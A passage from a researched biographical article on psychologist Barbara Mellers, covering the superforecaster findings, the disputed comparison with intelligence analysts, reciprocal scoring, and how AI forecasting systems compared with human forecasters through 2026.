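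Superforecasters also worked much harder. In Year 2, they answered an average of 95 questions and made 7.8 forecasts on each, while members of regular teams averaged 61 questions and 1.6 forecasts on each. Updating forecasts more often can improve a score that covers every day a question is open. Mellers and colleagues checked that training and teamwork still helped after accounting for the timing and number of forecasts, but they did not report the same check for the superforecasters' teams.

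Luck is a less plausible explanation. If the superforecasters had mostly been lucky in Year 1, their scores should have moved toward the average in Year 2, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. In their study of 743 participants, they also found that accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, and that better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

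The elite teams may have helped superforecasters even if their scores stayed stable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65. With that correlation, a group two standard deviations better than average in one year should be only about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. If the superforecasters did not decline at all, something probably offset the expected drop. Better teammates and greater effort are the most likely causes, but this rough calculation cannot separate them.

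Mellers and her co-authors reached a similar view in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), concluding that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They found support for four explanations: ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a richer working environment. However, the word "discovered" can mislead. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) pointed out that every group has a top 2%, and that there is no evidence of a natural gap between superforecasters and the rest.

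Two years later, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested superforecasters on other kinds of judgment. In one task, people put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible". In others, they had to choose useful evidence or revise a probability. Superforecasters did as well as or better than regular forecasters and Penn undergraduates. But the regular forecasters in this study had received no training and worked alone, so the results could reflect what superforecasters learned during the tournament as well as the abilities they brought to it.

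A later paper, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, 2021), examined how the forecasts differed and separated three influences on their accuracy. It illustrated these influences with a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the chance of two heads, which is 25%.

- Information: a forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
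- Bias: a forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and is too high on average.
- Noise: a forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also switches between 0% and 50%. These changes have nothing to do with the outcome.

Satopää and his co-authors found that training, teamwork and elite teams all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. The result for training was surprising because Mellers and her colleagues had designed it partly to correct biases. According to slides on the same research from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while teamwork and elite teams also reduced bias and improved the use of information.

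The analysis makes the superforecasters' advantage easier to describe, but it does not show how much of that advantage came from selection. Their forecasts may have been less noisy because the researchers had picked more disciplined people or because teammates corrected each other's mistakes, and both would produce the same result in the model.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about the project is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could see classified information. Luckbox repeats it and quotes Mellers's remark that this was "the good news and the bad news". The claim is older than the study people usually cite for it. David Ignatius wrote in *The Washington Post* on November 1, 2013, that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts and other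 secret data.

A study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA program manager, and his colleagues is usually cited for the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts. In their 2017 paper, Mellers and colleagues cited it as showing a margin of roughly 30% on the same questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, explain that the study instead compared two combined forecasts on 139 questions from Year 3. One came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and the other from the project's best aggregation rule, applied to a pool of regular forecasters and superforecasters. The project's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate, but there was no separate result for superforecasters.

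Ignatius could not have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen figures from Year 2, when superforecasters worked on more than 100 questions, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know what his source showed him.

Even the 34.7% is partly due to how the forecasts were combined rather than who made them. The research consultancy Arb made this point in its review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). On the measure Goldstein used, where lower is better, the project's best aggregation rule scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23. But the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. So the large lead appeared when the project used a better aggregation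 rule, which nobody had tried on the analysts' forecasts.

Goldstein's team picked the winning rule after seeing the results, which could have exaggerated its lead, but several of the project's other rules were within 2% of it. The difference in method is a more serious problem, because it makes the study poor evidence that the volunteers were better forecasters than the analysts. The study is still good evidence that volunteers without clearances can produce very accurate forecasts when researchers combine their answers well.

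Superforecasters may still have been more accurate than the analysts. In Year 4, the project gave them their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the project's best rule. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, whose company sells superforecasters' predictions, use this to suggest indirectly that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market too. That seems plausible, but the comparison combines results from different years and questions, and a nonsignificant difference does not prove that the superforecaster market and the rule were equally accurate.

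The analysts in the market were not representative either. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) notes that they were a small, self-selected part of the intelligence community and may have been better at numerical forecasting than their colleagues. If so, typical analysts would have done worse. But analysts usually specialize, and the questions covered the whole world. In a comment on Arb's review, Christian Ruhl gave the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the ruble. It is unclear from the market's records how often analysts were forecasting in their own fields, where their expertise should have helped most.

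## Honors, current roles and work since the tournament

### Honors

The National Science Foundation made Mellers a Presidential Young Investigator in 1985. The award supported researchers early in their university careers, and hers lasted five years. Wharton calls her a "five-year" Young Investigator, which fits a single award, so the Alliance for Decision Education's description of her as a "five-time winner" appears to be a mistake.

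She has also served as president of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and sat on its executive board. Neither Wharton nor the Alliance says when she was president.

Her best-known honor is the 2017 Thomas C. Schelling Award, which she shared with Tetlock. The Harvard Kennedy School gives the award for intellectual work that has had "a transformative impact on public policy" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2017), and presented it to the couple on April 6. Earlier winners include Kahneman (2006), Esther Duflo (2011) and Amartya Sen (2012).

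The Penn Almanac's notice of the award, *Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock* (2017), says that the superforecasters had greater predictive power than CIA analysts and that intelligence agencies adapted the system for their own use. The comparison with the CIA goes beyond the evidence from the analysts' prediction market. Mellers and her co-authors were more modest about policy in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), where they judged that forecasting tournaments had played "a largely peripheral role" in policy debates.

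### Current roles

In mid-2026 Penn still listed Mellers as the Heyman professor, with appointments in both schools and two courses on judgment and decisions. She writes on her department page that she now focuses on the implications of people's errors. For example, she found that juries make more mistakes than most people consider acceptable, and argues that if this is so, society should reconsider irreversible sentences such as the death penalty.

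Penn's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics also lists Mellers among its experts. According to its page *Barbara Mellers, PhD*, her interests include nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that lead people to better decisions. Penn's Annenberg Public Policy Center also has a page on her.

Her positions outside Penn are less certain. The Alliance for Decision Education, a nonprofit that promotes teaching decision-making in schools, has interviewed her and publishes a profile of her, but gives her no title in the organization. The undated profile also lists her on the scientific advisory board of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, though she may have left since.

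### Counterfactual forecasts and Good Judgment Inc.

After the ACE tournament, Mellers and Tetlock entered a second IARPA competition, FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings), with a team that included some of the superforecasters. A counterfactual forecast is about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. The example in Luckbox is Hitler being born a girl.

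Nobody can rerun the twentieth century to score such a forecast. Mellers told the magazine that the researchers used simulated games instead. The organizers can return to an earlier point in a game, change one thing, play on many times and count the results, which gives them a true answer to score forecasts against. Games are somewhat less realistic, since a person who understands a game's rules may not understand a war.

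Mellers's biographies at Penn and the Alliance mention her work on the Good Judgment Project but no position at Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of it. She probably doesn't work there now, but the biographies don't rule out that she helped found it or has a financial interest in it.

### Reciprocal scoring

Games cannot settle most of the questions that governments care about. Some answers will not be known for decades, and others never will be, because a government that adopts a policy cannot also observe what would have happened without it. Without an answer, researchers cannot calculate a Brier score or reward the better forecaster.

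Mellers helped develop reciprocal scoring, a method for scoring forecasts when the true answer is not available. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. Five members of the other team answer 100, 300, 500, 600 and 900 million, so the median is 500 million. A forecaster who said 450 million misses the median by 50 million, while one who said 100 million misses it by 400 million, eight times as far. Because the prize depends on the squared distance, the second error counts 64 times as much.

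Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another could agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is stable if all three give it, because anyone who switches loses the prize. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and that all three expect careful research to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the research too.

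They also give a more general model. A forecaster who answers f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, θ, and π(f − m)² for missing the other forecasters' average, m. Here α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average of what she expects the two to be:

f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(m)] / (α + π)

If her research points to 400 million, and she believes other people's research is right on average, she expects both the truth and their average to be 400 million. She should then answer 400 million whatever the size of the prize.

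This result depends heavily on the assumption that people's information is unbiased. If everybody makes the same mistake, their forecasts will match and they will still win prizes. The authors reply that forecasters with strong records are usually well calibrated, but a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss would prove little, but reciprocal scoring cannot detect a repeated error in the same direction.

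The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. A forecaster who finds an obscure article may ignore it if she thinks the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, one reader cannot move the median of 50 forecasts without persuading a good number of teammates.

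The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Each person was randomly assigned to be told that prizes would go to those closest to the real outcomes, to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, or to winners drawn by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for those in the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those rewarded for matching the panel did slightly but significantly worse than those rewarded for matching the outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

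So rewarding people for predicting a good panel's judgments makes them try harder, with little loss of accuracy over a few weeks. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the next century, because the panel itself may be wrong over that period.

The second study applied the method to policy. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. The difference between the estimates was the predicted effect of the policy. The researchers told the teams to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately. Otherwise a mask mandate might seem to cause deaths, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. The forecasters converged on a ranking that the researchers considered sound even in hindsight. But the method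 rewards forecasters for agreeing, so their agreement alone is not evidence that they were right.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, some of Mellers's past co-authors proposed using the method for threats to humanity's survival, which many researchers think include advanced AI (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). Mellers did not co-write the paper, and the proposal is not itself evidence that the method forecasts AI risk accurately.

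### Human and algorithmic predictions

In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), Mellers, McCoy and colleagues examined the division of labor between people and algorithms. The debate goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies in which experts and statistical formulas made predictions from the same data. The formulas almost always did as well as the experts or better. Mellers and her colleagues argued that this finding applies only in part to world politics.

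Their main reason is a shortage of comparable cases. A psychiatrist can base a prediction on test results from thousands of patients, but there has been only one Syrian civil war. Analysts can compare it with earlier civil wars, which are fewer than patients and differ more from one another. Even the outcomes can be hard to classify. In 2023 people still disagreed about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities. The most important events, such as nuclear war, are also rare, so a model has little data to learn from.

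Mellers and her co-authors still saw three important uses for algorithms:

- Combining forecasts. How far the Good Judgment Project's rule should push the crowd's average away from 50% depended on how much information people shared. Large groups of independent forecasters needed a big push. Regular teams needed less, and superforecaster teams, whose members discussed everything, needed none.
- Explaining accuracy. The model of bias, information and noise, for example, helped the researchers work out why their methods had succeeded.
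- Working alongside people. In another IARPA project, forecasters could consult a model's predictions on questions such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi, and a program weighted the human and machine answers by past accuracy and by how similar they were. The combination beat the human forecasters alone.

The authors expected such hybrids to improve forecasts greatly. They doubted that people would hand over control to algorithms anytime soon, and added, "nor do we think they should". In their view, people are better at choosing questions and adapting to sudden change, while algorithms are more consistent and are immune to social pressure, but can be rigid.

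### AI forecasters in 2026

The algorithms in that paper were mostly statistical models and rules for combining answers. Language models, by contrast, can read the news, search for precedents and reason about an event that has happened only once. Their forecasts have improved very quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. By July 2026 that lead had probably gone. In the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the researchers could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above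 the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that the typical superforecaster had a score of 68.9 that autumn, compared with 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for an ordinary person. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50.

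However, the human score is based on predictions the institute last collected from superforecasters in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and had rarely updated their answers. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but Mellers's experiments on teamwork support this objection. It also suspected that some AI systems were partly copying market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

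A competition at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses new human forecasts each season to avoid the problem of old ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' average score per question is below zero when the professionals are ahead.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
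|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals' large lead of 2025 has clearly gone, though this does not prove that the teams are equal. The best professionals still have an edge. When Wilson ranked everybody individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

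The results weaken the 2023 paper's case that world politics is poorly suited to algorithms. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, offers one explanation. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Precedents may therefore be easier to find than they seemed, although some events, such as the Syrian civil war, remain unique.

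People may keep their advantage over AI longer on the counterfactual and policy questions that Mellers took up after the tournament. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. To test forecasts of cause and effect, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing, much as Mellers's team used simulated games.

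Mellers and her co-authors held that people should keep control of decisions, but gave few reasons beyond the strengths they saw in human forecasters. Those reasons become weaker as AI improves, though greater accuracy would not determine which outcomes to prefer or who should answer for a bad decision. A government could rely on a machine's probabilities and still decide for itself which risks to accept. Mellers appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance in 2025 or 2026.

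Harford argues that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He cites a finding by Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. An official who uses a machine to estimate the probability may get a more accurate forecast but miss that effect.
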